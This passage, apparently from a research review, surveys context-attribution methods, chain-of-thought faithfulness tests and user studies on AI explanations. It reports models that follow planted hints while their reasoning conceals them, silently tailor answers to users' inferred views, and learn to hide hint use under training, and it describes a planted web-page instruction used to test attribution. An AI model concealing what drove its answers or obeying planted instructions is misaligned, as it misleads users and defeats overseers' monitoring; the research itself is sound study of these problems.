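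A linear model fits redundant sentences less well. In the voter example, an ordinary linear fit to all eight subsets gives B and C a weight of 2.32 each and A a weight of 0, so B and C share the credit, as they do with Shapley values. (LASSO would shrink the weights somewhat.) But the fitted model predicts a 76% chance of the answer when one of the two sentences remains and 24% when neither does, while the true figures are 90% and 10%. The scores identify the right sentences but don't show that either one would have been enough.

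### Longer contexts and single words

With a large model and a long document, even leave-one-out can take far more computation than generating the response did. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds it up by combining several approximations. It stores intermediate results for the text before each deletion, which in theory avoids about half of the computation. It also scores whole paragraphs first and discards the unimportant ones. This works because, in the paper's tests, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

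AttriBoT's most drastic approximation is to calculate the scores with a smaller model from the same family. The scores from a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model's scores correlated at 0.88. Together, the approximations made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so explaining a response could take about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. But because AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, it has the same problem with redundant sentences.

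Xiao and colleagues designed TokenShapley for detail more than speed, because a user may want to know where a particular name or date came from, and a highlighted sentence can contain several. The method stores every token in the context together with an embedding of the words just before it. To explain the "5" in "The deadline is October 5", it searches the context for places where the preceding words resemble "The deadline is October" and checks whether the next token is also "5". Shapley values for this matching procedure take little enough computation that they can be calculated exactly.

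The values are exact for the matching procedure but not for the LLM, which TokenShapley never runs on a shortened context. On a dataset where people had marked the source passage of each key word, TokenShapley found the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama-3-8B, compared with 83.9% for a method based on the model's internal states. However, the marked passage may not be what influenced the model. When Xiao and colleagues instead deleted the top-scored sentences from news articles, the log-probability of Llama-3-8B's summaries fell by 1.01 using TokenShapley's scores and by 1.38 using ContextCite's scores from 64 random subsets.

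### Testing whether the scores are faithful

The most common test of faithfulness is to delete the highest-scored parts. If the model relied on those parts, the original response should become much less probable. The test can mislead when sentences are redundant. In the voter example, deleting B alone would barely change the response's probability. Deleting several sentences at once reduces this problem, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues report results for deleting the top one, three and five.

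A second test checks all the scores, not only the highest. It takes new random subsets of the context and adds up the scores of the sentences in each. It then compares the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the actual probabilities of the response given each subset. Faithful scores should predict which subsets make the response more likely.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 random subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on text similarity, gradients and attention weights. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that control how much each token draws on the others. The attention-based method came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, which suggests that a method may work on one model and fail on another.

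Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the top-scored parts step by step, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the method found influential parts sooner. For Llama-3-8B answering questions about short passages, the area was 57.0 with L-SHAP, 56.4 with C-LIME and 54.9 with leave-one-out, compared with 38.5 for PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software library's own method for text. MExGen's methods did better than PartitionSHAP in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Leave-one-out, a simple method, was usually close behind C-LIME and L-SHAP, perhaps because few of the passages depended on redundant information.

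They also asked two LLMs to each rank parts of the input by importance to a summary it had just written. For the smaller model, Granite-3.3-8B, C-LIME's area was about twice that of the model's own ranking when probabilities were available (18.9 against 9.5 on one dataset). For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the two areas were as close as 14.1 and 13.5.

All of these tests measure the effect of removing text, and MExGen and ContextCite produce their scores the same way. Good results mean that the scores describe how the model responds to shortened inputs, but they don't reveal the computation inside the model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations do not fully characterize how a model generates its output.

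People's impressions of faithfulness are a poor substitute for these tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company highlighted articles and their summaries, and asked which highlights better explained how the model had produced the summary. The practitioners preferred scores based on BERTScore to scores based on the model's own probabilities, by 57% to 35%, although the probability-based scores had performed best across the deletion tests. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, when the two had performed almost equally. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant difference in perceived faithfulness between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, even though PartitionSHAP had been clearly worse at finding the text that influenced summaries by the model used in the survey.

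The practitioners were probably judging plausibility, since they could not see what the model had used. The survey also left out articles with obvious errors, so it could not show whether highlights help people notice a wrong summary.

### When faithful methods disagree

Two reasonable methods can rank the same sentences differently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues kept the algorithm and the responses fixed and changed only the scalarizer. One scalarizer tracks the probability of the exact original wording, while others track how much a new response resembles it. For summaries explained with C-LIME, the rankings based on the model's probabilities had correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on text similarity, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A user who sees only one set of highlights cannot tell that another scalarizer would have changed them.

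Some of the disagreement is unavoidable. In the voter example with two redundant sentences, B and C, predicting the effect of removing either one requires a score of about 0.02 for each, but predicting the effect of removing both requires scores that add up to 0.82. No pair of numbers can meet both requirements, so any method that gives each sentence one score and adds the scores up must misrepresent at least one of these effects, however much computing power it uses.

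Attribution to the input also explains little when the user supplies no document. If someone asks whether two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the method can score only the words of the question. The population figures behind the answer came from the model's training, so highlighting words in the question cannot show whether those figures are right.

### Can attribution reveal a wrong answer?

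Engineers can use attribution to investigate known errors. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures by small models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and multistep tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the response, then traced the model's preference for the wrong token back to the input. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the model used a comma. The scores showed that the word "commas" in the instructions had not reduced the model's preference for the comma.

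Tan and colleagues found a clear pair of tokens in only about a fifth of the failures. In those cases, scores on the input alone explained most of the errors in every area except mathematics. Many of the mathematical errors, such as a wrong digit in the value of 1.0175 to the 20th power, remained unexplained even after a closer look at the model's layers. The procedure also requires someone to know the right answer in advance, and a chatbot user does not.

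Cohen-Wang and colleagues come closer to the user's problem of deciding which answers to trust. They reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sentences that produced it do not support it. To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B the top-scored sentences for each of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model separated its right answers from its wrong ones substantially better with these sentences than with the whole context. People might also check answers better with less to read, but this experiment tested an LLM.

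ContextCite was also good at finding planted text. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, such as an order to ignore the question and report that a candidate has dropped out of an election. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the context in more than 95% of cases. Most readers would be suspicious of an answer if they saw such an instruction highlighted, but a sentence with an outdated deadline looks like any other.

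### What readers make of the highlights

Evaluations with people often ask for their opinions of explanations. *CafGa* (2025) describes a tool that lets people choose which words to group together before the software scores them. Ten participants used it to make explanations, which raters later found the most helpful in 64% of comparisons. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) had participants rate SHAP-based scores for code that an LLM had written or summarized. Median ratings for faithfulness and usefulness were mostly 4 out of 5. The paper interprets these high ratings as agreement with the scores about which parts of the input mattered most. But participants can agree with scores because they match their expectations, and neither result shows whether anyone caught a wrong answer.

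In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants rated a model as significantly more trustworthy when shaded highlights or reference numbers linked its responses to a source. Like other trust ratings, these do not measure whether participants accepted the right answers.

*HoT* (2025) did test whether people could judge answers, but its highlights come from the LLM itself, which marks key facts in the question and in its reasoning as it writes, rather than from computed scores. Participants saw the reasoning with or without highlights and had up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. They took 47 seconds on average with highlights and 62 seconds without. They also judged correct answers more accurately with highlights, but the paper also reports that highlights tended to make people believe that an answer was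 accurate.

In signal detection terms, that tendency suggests a lower threshold for accepting answers. Computed scores might affect readers differently, since they can expose a source the model misread or an instruction an attacker planted. The direct evidence from people still comes from the hotel-review experiment, in which highlights on a classifier's input raised discrimination only slightly from near zero.

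## Do a model's own explanations describe how it reached its answer?

Attribution can show that a sentence influenced an answer, but not how the model used it. Self-explanations seem to fill this gap because they lay out a line of reasoning in plain language. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that use reasoning traces, also called chains of thought (CoT), and estimated that 244 of them treat the traces as a way of interpreting the model.

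### Traces, summaries and justifications

A model has its reasoning trace in context when it generates an answer, so the trace can influence the answer, though it may not. A post-hoc justification is written after the answer, so it cannot have influenced it. The justification may even come from a different model. Palod and colleagues, for example, had DeepSeek V3 write justifications for answers by DeepSeek-R1.

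Commercial chatbots usually show a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic's most recent models return a summary only if the developer requests one. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises developers not to show users the raw traces of its open models, because the traces may contain harmful content or the developer's private instructions. In ChatGPT, a summarizer model reviews the trace and blocks harmful content.

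A summary can therefore mislead users if it misrepresents the trace or if the trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but users can't check them against the raw trace. Most research is on the trace, and much of it uses open-weight models, which anyone can run and whose full traces are readable.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. Researchers then check whether the explanation mentions it:

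acknowledgment rate = switches to the hinted answer where the explanation mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed the model example questions whose right answers followed a pattern, such as always being option A. The pattern influenced the model's later answers, but the model's explanations did not mention it.

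*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives an example with the question of whether one can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that the coin would probably sink or get stuck, and answered no. With a hint that cited a professor, it wrote that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and answered yes. The second trace reads like an independent argument and does not mention the professor. (Yes is the right answer, but neither trace gives the main reason, which is that mercury is denser than ordinary coins, so they float on it.)

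Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases, and those of DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace was no sign that the hint had been disclosed.

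Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal:

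| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates are also the most like everyday chat, where people offer opinions and refer back to earlier answers but rarely paste in a stolen answer key.

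Young also searched for keywords separately in the traces and in the final responses. About 87.5% of the traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the responses did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword matching is crude, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. Every hint in this experiment led to a wrong answer, so the traces often contained a useful warning that someone reading only the response would have missed.

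The percentages depend heavily on the judge, usually another LLM, that decides what counts as acknowledgment. Young measured an overall rate of 69.7% with the main judge and 82.6% with a second procedure. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the figure that Chen, Benton and colleagues had published. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication designed by a human and run by an automated research system, suggests that the choice of judge explains part of this gap. When an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged DeepSeek-R1's traces, the rate was close to Chen, Benton and colleagues' figure. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found much more acknowledgment in the same traces. Comparisons between models within one experiment are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

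The replication covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them at some of the highest rates and rarely mentioned them. But the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning from these and other recent commercial models, so the full traces may have mentioned hints that the summaries left out. All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes find the right answer by themselves on a second try, and leaving out questions where that had happened reduced it to 19 points. The gap works in users' favor, since a warning matters most when the hint is wrong.

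Chatbots that can read a user's email or files may also pick up hints that nobody planted. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's own views. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, and were either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. The researchers then calculated how often a model silently took the user's side:

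silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the user's view × (1 − share of those answers whose trace records the decision to do so)

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the user's views came through a tool, or when the model had to infer them, than when the user's message stated them. The gap between the message and tool conditions ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A person who asks such a chatbot for an impartial view may get their own opinion back, with arguments for it but no indication of where it came from.

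### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Another way to test faithfulness is to change the reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find what share of all Huhulians have at least four. In its trace, it multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which is correct. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The edit changed the model's answer, so the model was using what was written in the trace.

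In other runs, the researchers cut the trace short after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. The model's answer with the full trace differed from its answer with no trace more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could answer most of the science questions without a trace (96% of the easiest set), whereas a trace raised its accuracy in algebra from 28% to 43%. Much of the reasoning on the easy questions apparently accompanied an answer the model would have given anyway.

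Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a trace helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers, and whether its exact wording carries information that a human reader would not notice. Accuracy did not improve when they replaced the trace with rows of dots, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals.

On most tasks, larger models relied less on their traces, probably because they could do more without them. This gives some reason to doubt that better models will explain themselves better. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also inserts errors into traces, similarly links a trace's effect on the answer to the difficulty of the task.

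*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a way to relate the two kinds of test. In a faithful explanation, information flows from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer. In an unfaithful model, information can also flow directly from the prompt to the answer. Corrupting the trace tests whether the model uses it, while planting a hint can expose influences that the trace leaves out. A trace can do well on the first test and badly on the second. In the mercury example, the hint may have changed the argument about the coin, and the argument may then have produced the answer. The trace would have affected the answer, but a reader would still not know why the argument changed.

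### The dispute over reading traces as reasons

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* against treating traces as thoughts. They think a trace can improve a model's answers without meaning anything to a human reader. Their best evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. The training data included a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took, so the researchers could check every step of a model's trace. Valid traces were only loosely associated with correct paths. In another experiment, the researchers paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. Models trained entirely on these mismatched records found correct paths about as often as models trained on the right ones, and sometimes more often. Only a mixture of right and wrong records reduced accuracy, which suggests that a consistent pattern helped the models more than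 correct steps did.

A maze solver is very different from a chatbot, but Kambhampati and colleagues found something similar with general-purpose language models. Models trained on wrong traces paired with right answers did better at answering questions than models trained on right traces. They also note that an early version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it to make the traces more readable. They argue that any resemblance between a trace and human reasoning may be accidental, so users should base their trust on checking the answer itself.

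Other evidence suggests that models often settle on an answer early. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes applied before the model wrote any of its trace were about as accurate as an LLM that read the whole trace at predicting whether the model would use a hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Boppana and colleagues, who call traces "performative" when the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

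Emmons and colleagues argued the opposing view in 2025: if a model needs to write out its working to follow a hint, it will leave evidence that it followed the hint. Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested this on eleven models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). Their simple hint stated the wrong answer outright, and their complex hint gave it as (X + D) mod 4. Each letter stands for its place in the alphabet counted from zero, and "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which is option C.

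GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints 38 percentage points more often than chance would explain. With complex hints, the excess fell to 5 points, and it was also close to zero for most of the other models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but its reasoning nearly always showed the calculation. Models usually wrote out the working even for hints they could have decoded without it.

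Dhoot and colleagues point out a weakness in these results: a model may ignore a complex hint simply because using it takes too much work. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, an earlier study by the evaluation group METR, largely avoids this problem by using mathematics problems that the models could not solve and prompts that made them use the clues reliably. Among 21,272 traces where the model needed to write out its reasoning to understand the clue, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

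METR judged faithfulness more leniently than most hint tests do. For example, a model given the clue "7 + 8 × 2" might write that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, before adding 7 and answering 23. A strict judge would call this trace unfaithful because the dream story is false. METR accepted such a trace because it shows the calculation that led to the answer. An LLM that saw only the problem and the model's output detected 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions.

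Zaman and Srivastava object to hint tests on related grounds. Any short text must leave out most of what the network did, and they argue that a missing hint may make a trace incomplete without making it false. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers gave models more computation for answering, the share of traces that mentioned the hint rose as high as 90% in some settings. But an omission can mislead a user as much as a false statement can. Someone who reads an argument about mercury and coins would want to know that the model had argued the opposite until a professor's name came up.

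The two sides are partly answering different questions. METR wants to know whether an overseer can detect, for example, that a model is planning sabotage. A trace can be good evidence of that even if it contains false statements. Kambhampati and colleagues are concerned about users who treat a trace as a reason to believe the answer. METR's clues led to correct answers, so its detector showed where an answer came from, not whether it was right. The maze experiments show that traces can help without being meaningful, but they don't show that chatbots' traces are meaningless. The Huhulian example is evidence against that claim, because changing one number in the trace changed the rest of the calculation and the answer.

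Traces can also show less as models improve, because a model that can do more without writing anything down has to put less in its trace. Dhoot and colleagues found that most models needed a trace to multiply large numbers and take the remainder after division by 4, but Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well without one.

### Training models to report on themselves

Ordinary training does not reliably make traces more open. Dhoot and colleagues compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 from successive stages of its training. After learning from worked examples, the model concealed its use of a simple hint in 43% of the traces in which it followed one, corrected for chance. In many of the others, it worked out the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the hint and openly chose the hinted answer instead. Concealment rose to 57% after the next stage, which trained the model on preferences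 between pairs of responses. The model now followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it more often constructed an argument for the hinted answer and presented it as its own. The experiment covers only one family of models. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded the use of hints, the models learned to use them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

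Training directly for faithfulness is difficult because nobody has a set of correct explanations to train on. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers can't prepare such a set once and reuse it, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the model's decisions change when the input changes, and training alters those decisions. The paper therefore takes its training signal from altered inputs. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler substitute on classification tasks. An attribution method finds the word that most influenced the model's prediction, and the paper then trains the model to name that word when asked for an explanation.

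Some evidence suggests that models can learn to report on themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe internal processes, including how removing part of the input affects the output. A model's explanations of itself were more accurate than another model's explanations of it, even when the other model was more capable. The models often lacked this skill before training. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model's behavior drifted from what its training explanations described. Its self-explanations followed the drift, although the training data contained no information about it.

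*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models have some self-knowledge without special training. The researchers gave one model's explanation of its answer to a second model, which had to predict the first model's behavior. For comparison, they used an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations led to better predictions in every model family. So they evidently carry some information about the model that an outsider's explanation lacks, which is hard to reconcile with Sarkar's view that self-explanations are wholly outside what they explain. But a self-explanation can be more informative than an outsider's and still omit the hint that decided a particular answer.

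### Does faithfulness matter to the user?

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 99 people imagined they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. They saw suggestions in 11 styles, some with explanations. For two of the styles, the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation. Participants rated their trust in each response separately on a five-point scale, and the ratings did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60). But when they ranked responses side by side, they placed the false explanations below the ordinary ones.

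Chatbots normally show one response at a time, so the first result is closer to everyday use. It is still limited evidence because a headline has no right answer, the participants only reported their trust, and Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful without testing them. The ranking probably reflects how plausible the explanations seemed, since the participants, like the practitioners who compared highlights, could not see what the model had used.

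A reader who knows that an explanation is faithful still has to find any fault in it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly answers that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and accurately describes how it got there. If it divided 213 million by 440 million and got 68%, anyone who repeats the division will catch the mistake. If it divided 213 million by 300 million and got 71%, the arithmetic is correct, and only a reader who knows or looks up the continent's population will see the problem. Either check would work just as well on an argument that the chatbot made up after answering.

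Faithfulness matters more if the chatbot gave the wrong answer because the user had suggested it. A faithful explanation would mention the suggestion, so the user could see that their own guess isn't evidence, even without knowing any population figures. An unfaithful explanation would give figures instead, making the guess seem independently supported. Users can protect themselves with the researchers' method by asking the question again in a few new conversations, with the chatbot's memory turned off and without mentioning their guess. If the new answers consistently differ from the first, the guess probably influenced it, whatever reasons the chatbot gave.

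## Do written explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

An unfaithful explanation may still help people reject wrong answers. Researchers test whether written explanations help by comparing responses with and without them, so it is useful to know first how people treat answers with little support.

### Wrong answers with little support

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank, and about half of them also had access to an AI's replies. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, which made the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, wrong almost every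 time. Its recorded replies were one or two sentences long and sometimes included supporting detail, so they fall between a bare answer and a typical chatbot response. In one, the model answered that a character drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflects her practical nature. (She drives a Toyota.)

In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In the last experiment, participants declined 35% of the questions without the AI and 1% when its reply appeared automatically beside each question. Those who saw the replies answered more questions but got only 7% of them right, compared with 27% for those who didn't. In another experiment, participants rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

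A score of 7% is about what people would get by copying the AI. The researchers used 18 recorded replies, three for each question. One of the 18 was acceptable and another was half right, so someone who copied the replies would have scored between 6% and 11%.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. In the final experiment, among people who saw the AI's replies, this incentive raised the share of declined questions from 1% to 7% and the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. Participants offered it would still have done better by declining every question. Judging by the averages, they lost about 39 cents over the six questions, while people without the AI lost about 4 cents.

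These participants were not necessarily careless. Nobody told them that this AI would nearly always be wrong, and it is sensible to follow an AI that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether people reject good advice as rarely. But their experiments do show that people will accept a wrong answer with little argument behind it. Explanations that make answers more convincing therefore do little to protect readers from errors, because readers need a reason to doubt the answer.

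### What users think an explanation shows

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. Across the 48 attempts, participants agreed with 33 of ChatGPT's 34 correct first responses and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. When they agreed, their average confidence was about 6 out of 7 whether ChatGPT was right or wrong.

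Participants then retried the same questions using suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, they kept their original answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some felt surer because they had more information or had seen ChatGPT repeat itself, although neither makes a wrong answer right.

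Nine of the 16 participants also mistakenly thought that ChatGPT's responses gave at least a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers, especially when a response went step by step or included sources. A few participants who knew a lot about LLMs disagreed. One thought that ChatGPT had simply learned to produce text that looks like an explanation, because users find such text useful.

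### An experiment with eight kinds of response

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional assistant called Theta. They varied whether the response was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources. Each participant saw one response for each of the eight combinations, so Theta was right half the time. Participants did not know this and were not told whether their own answers were correct.

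The researchers based the questions on children's books of surprising facts and kept those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. They had ChatGPT write one explanation for the right answer to each question and one for the wrong answer. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and were real and relevant. Participants could open them but had instructions not to search the web themselves. This table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct:

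| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither explanation nor sources | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Each question had two options, so participants were correct only when they accepted Theta's right answers or rejected its wrong ones. Explanations alone raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but also of wrong answers, from 78.2% to 82.8%.

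Even with no explanation, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of difficult questions, whose wrong answers often seemed more plausible. The averages therefore give a negative d′, −0.33 with no additions and −0.17 with explanations. The explanations may have corrected a few misconceptions, but participants still could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The clearer change was that participants accepted answers more readily, with the response bias *c* moving from −0.61 to −0.86.

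The explanations did little to help participants notice errors. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made them less curious. When they saw only the answer, they wanted to ask a follow-up question after 71% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With explanations, both figures fell to 28%.

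Palod and colleagues found a similar tendency with their entrance-exam problems. Reasoning traces and explanations that gave only arguments for the AI's answer led people to judge more answers correct, whether or not they were, while explanations that also gave arguments against it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exception among ordinary explanations. On law school admission questions, LLM explanations helped people both accept right answers and recover from wrong ones.

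### Contradictions and sources

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. In another, the answer was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the figures given were 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so anyone who spotted a contradiction had good reason to reject the answer.

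Participants agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it was not. They agreed with about 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradiction seems to have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. Most people still accepted the answer even when the text contained the figures that disproved it. This comparison is less reliable than the main results because the contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions. Users who look for contradictions would also miss many wrong answers, since nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had none.

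Sources were more useful. On their own, they raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, with a d′ of 0.15. When the response already contained an explanation, as chatbot responses usually do, sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9% and left acceptance of right answers almost unchanged.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, and only 45 did so for all four responses that included sources. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still accepted the wrong answer in 63% of cases, but they gave the correct answer more often than those who had sources and did not click (37.0% versus 24.2%). The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

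Checking was more common in the think-aloud study, perhaps because a researcher was present. Participants answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One person had accepted a calculation based on the wrong Go board size, and noticed the mistake only after looking at a source. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants said the evidence behind the AI's output was their most important consideration, with or without explanations.

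### More persuasive wording

Kim and colleagues' explanations could supply facts that participants lacked. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on people who already had the facts. The 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year or whether a student would pass a class. For each case, they saw a table of details, such as the student's absences and weekly study time, and GPT-4o's prediction based on the same details.

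A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive or "extreme" style. For the extreme style, the researchers told GPT-4o to use propaganda and logical fallacies. The neutral explanation for one student cited good attendance and no failed classes. In the extreme version, GPT-4o wrote that the student was "destined to pass" and dismissed any other view as a baseless attack.

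The model was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the style, and participants learned after each decision whether they were right. Marusich and colleagues expected participants' accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The persuasive style produced a similar but weaker increase, and reliance declined with the extreme style, perhaps because readers found the text unconvincing.

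Relying more on a model that is right about 70% of the time should raise accuracy, unless the extra reliance comes when the model is wrong. An exploratory analysis suggests that explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. With the prediction alone, participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but adding explanations made them worse at telling the two apart.

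The lack of a difference in accuracy does not rule out a small benefit. If the model is right 70% of the time and people followed both its right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). An experiment with 80 people in each group could easily miss an effect of that size.

Participants took the longest to decide after reading extreme explanations, even though the timer started only when the whole text was on the screen. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction, compared with 31% with neutral explanations, 23% with persuasive ones and 24% with extreme ones, but these differences were not significant. Marusich and colleagues did not plan these comparisons in advance, so the results are better treated as ideas to test in further experiments than as established effects.

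### Explanations written to mislead

Other researchers have given people explanations written to defend wrong answers. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, for example, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate how true a series of news headlines or trivia statements seemed. Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could change their ratings. About half saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw a reason for it, written by the older model GPT-3.

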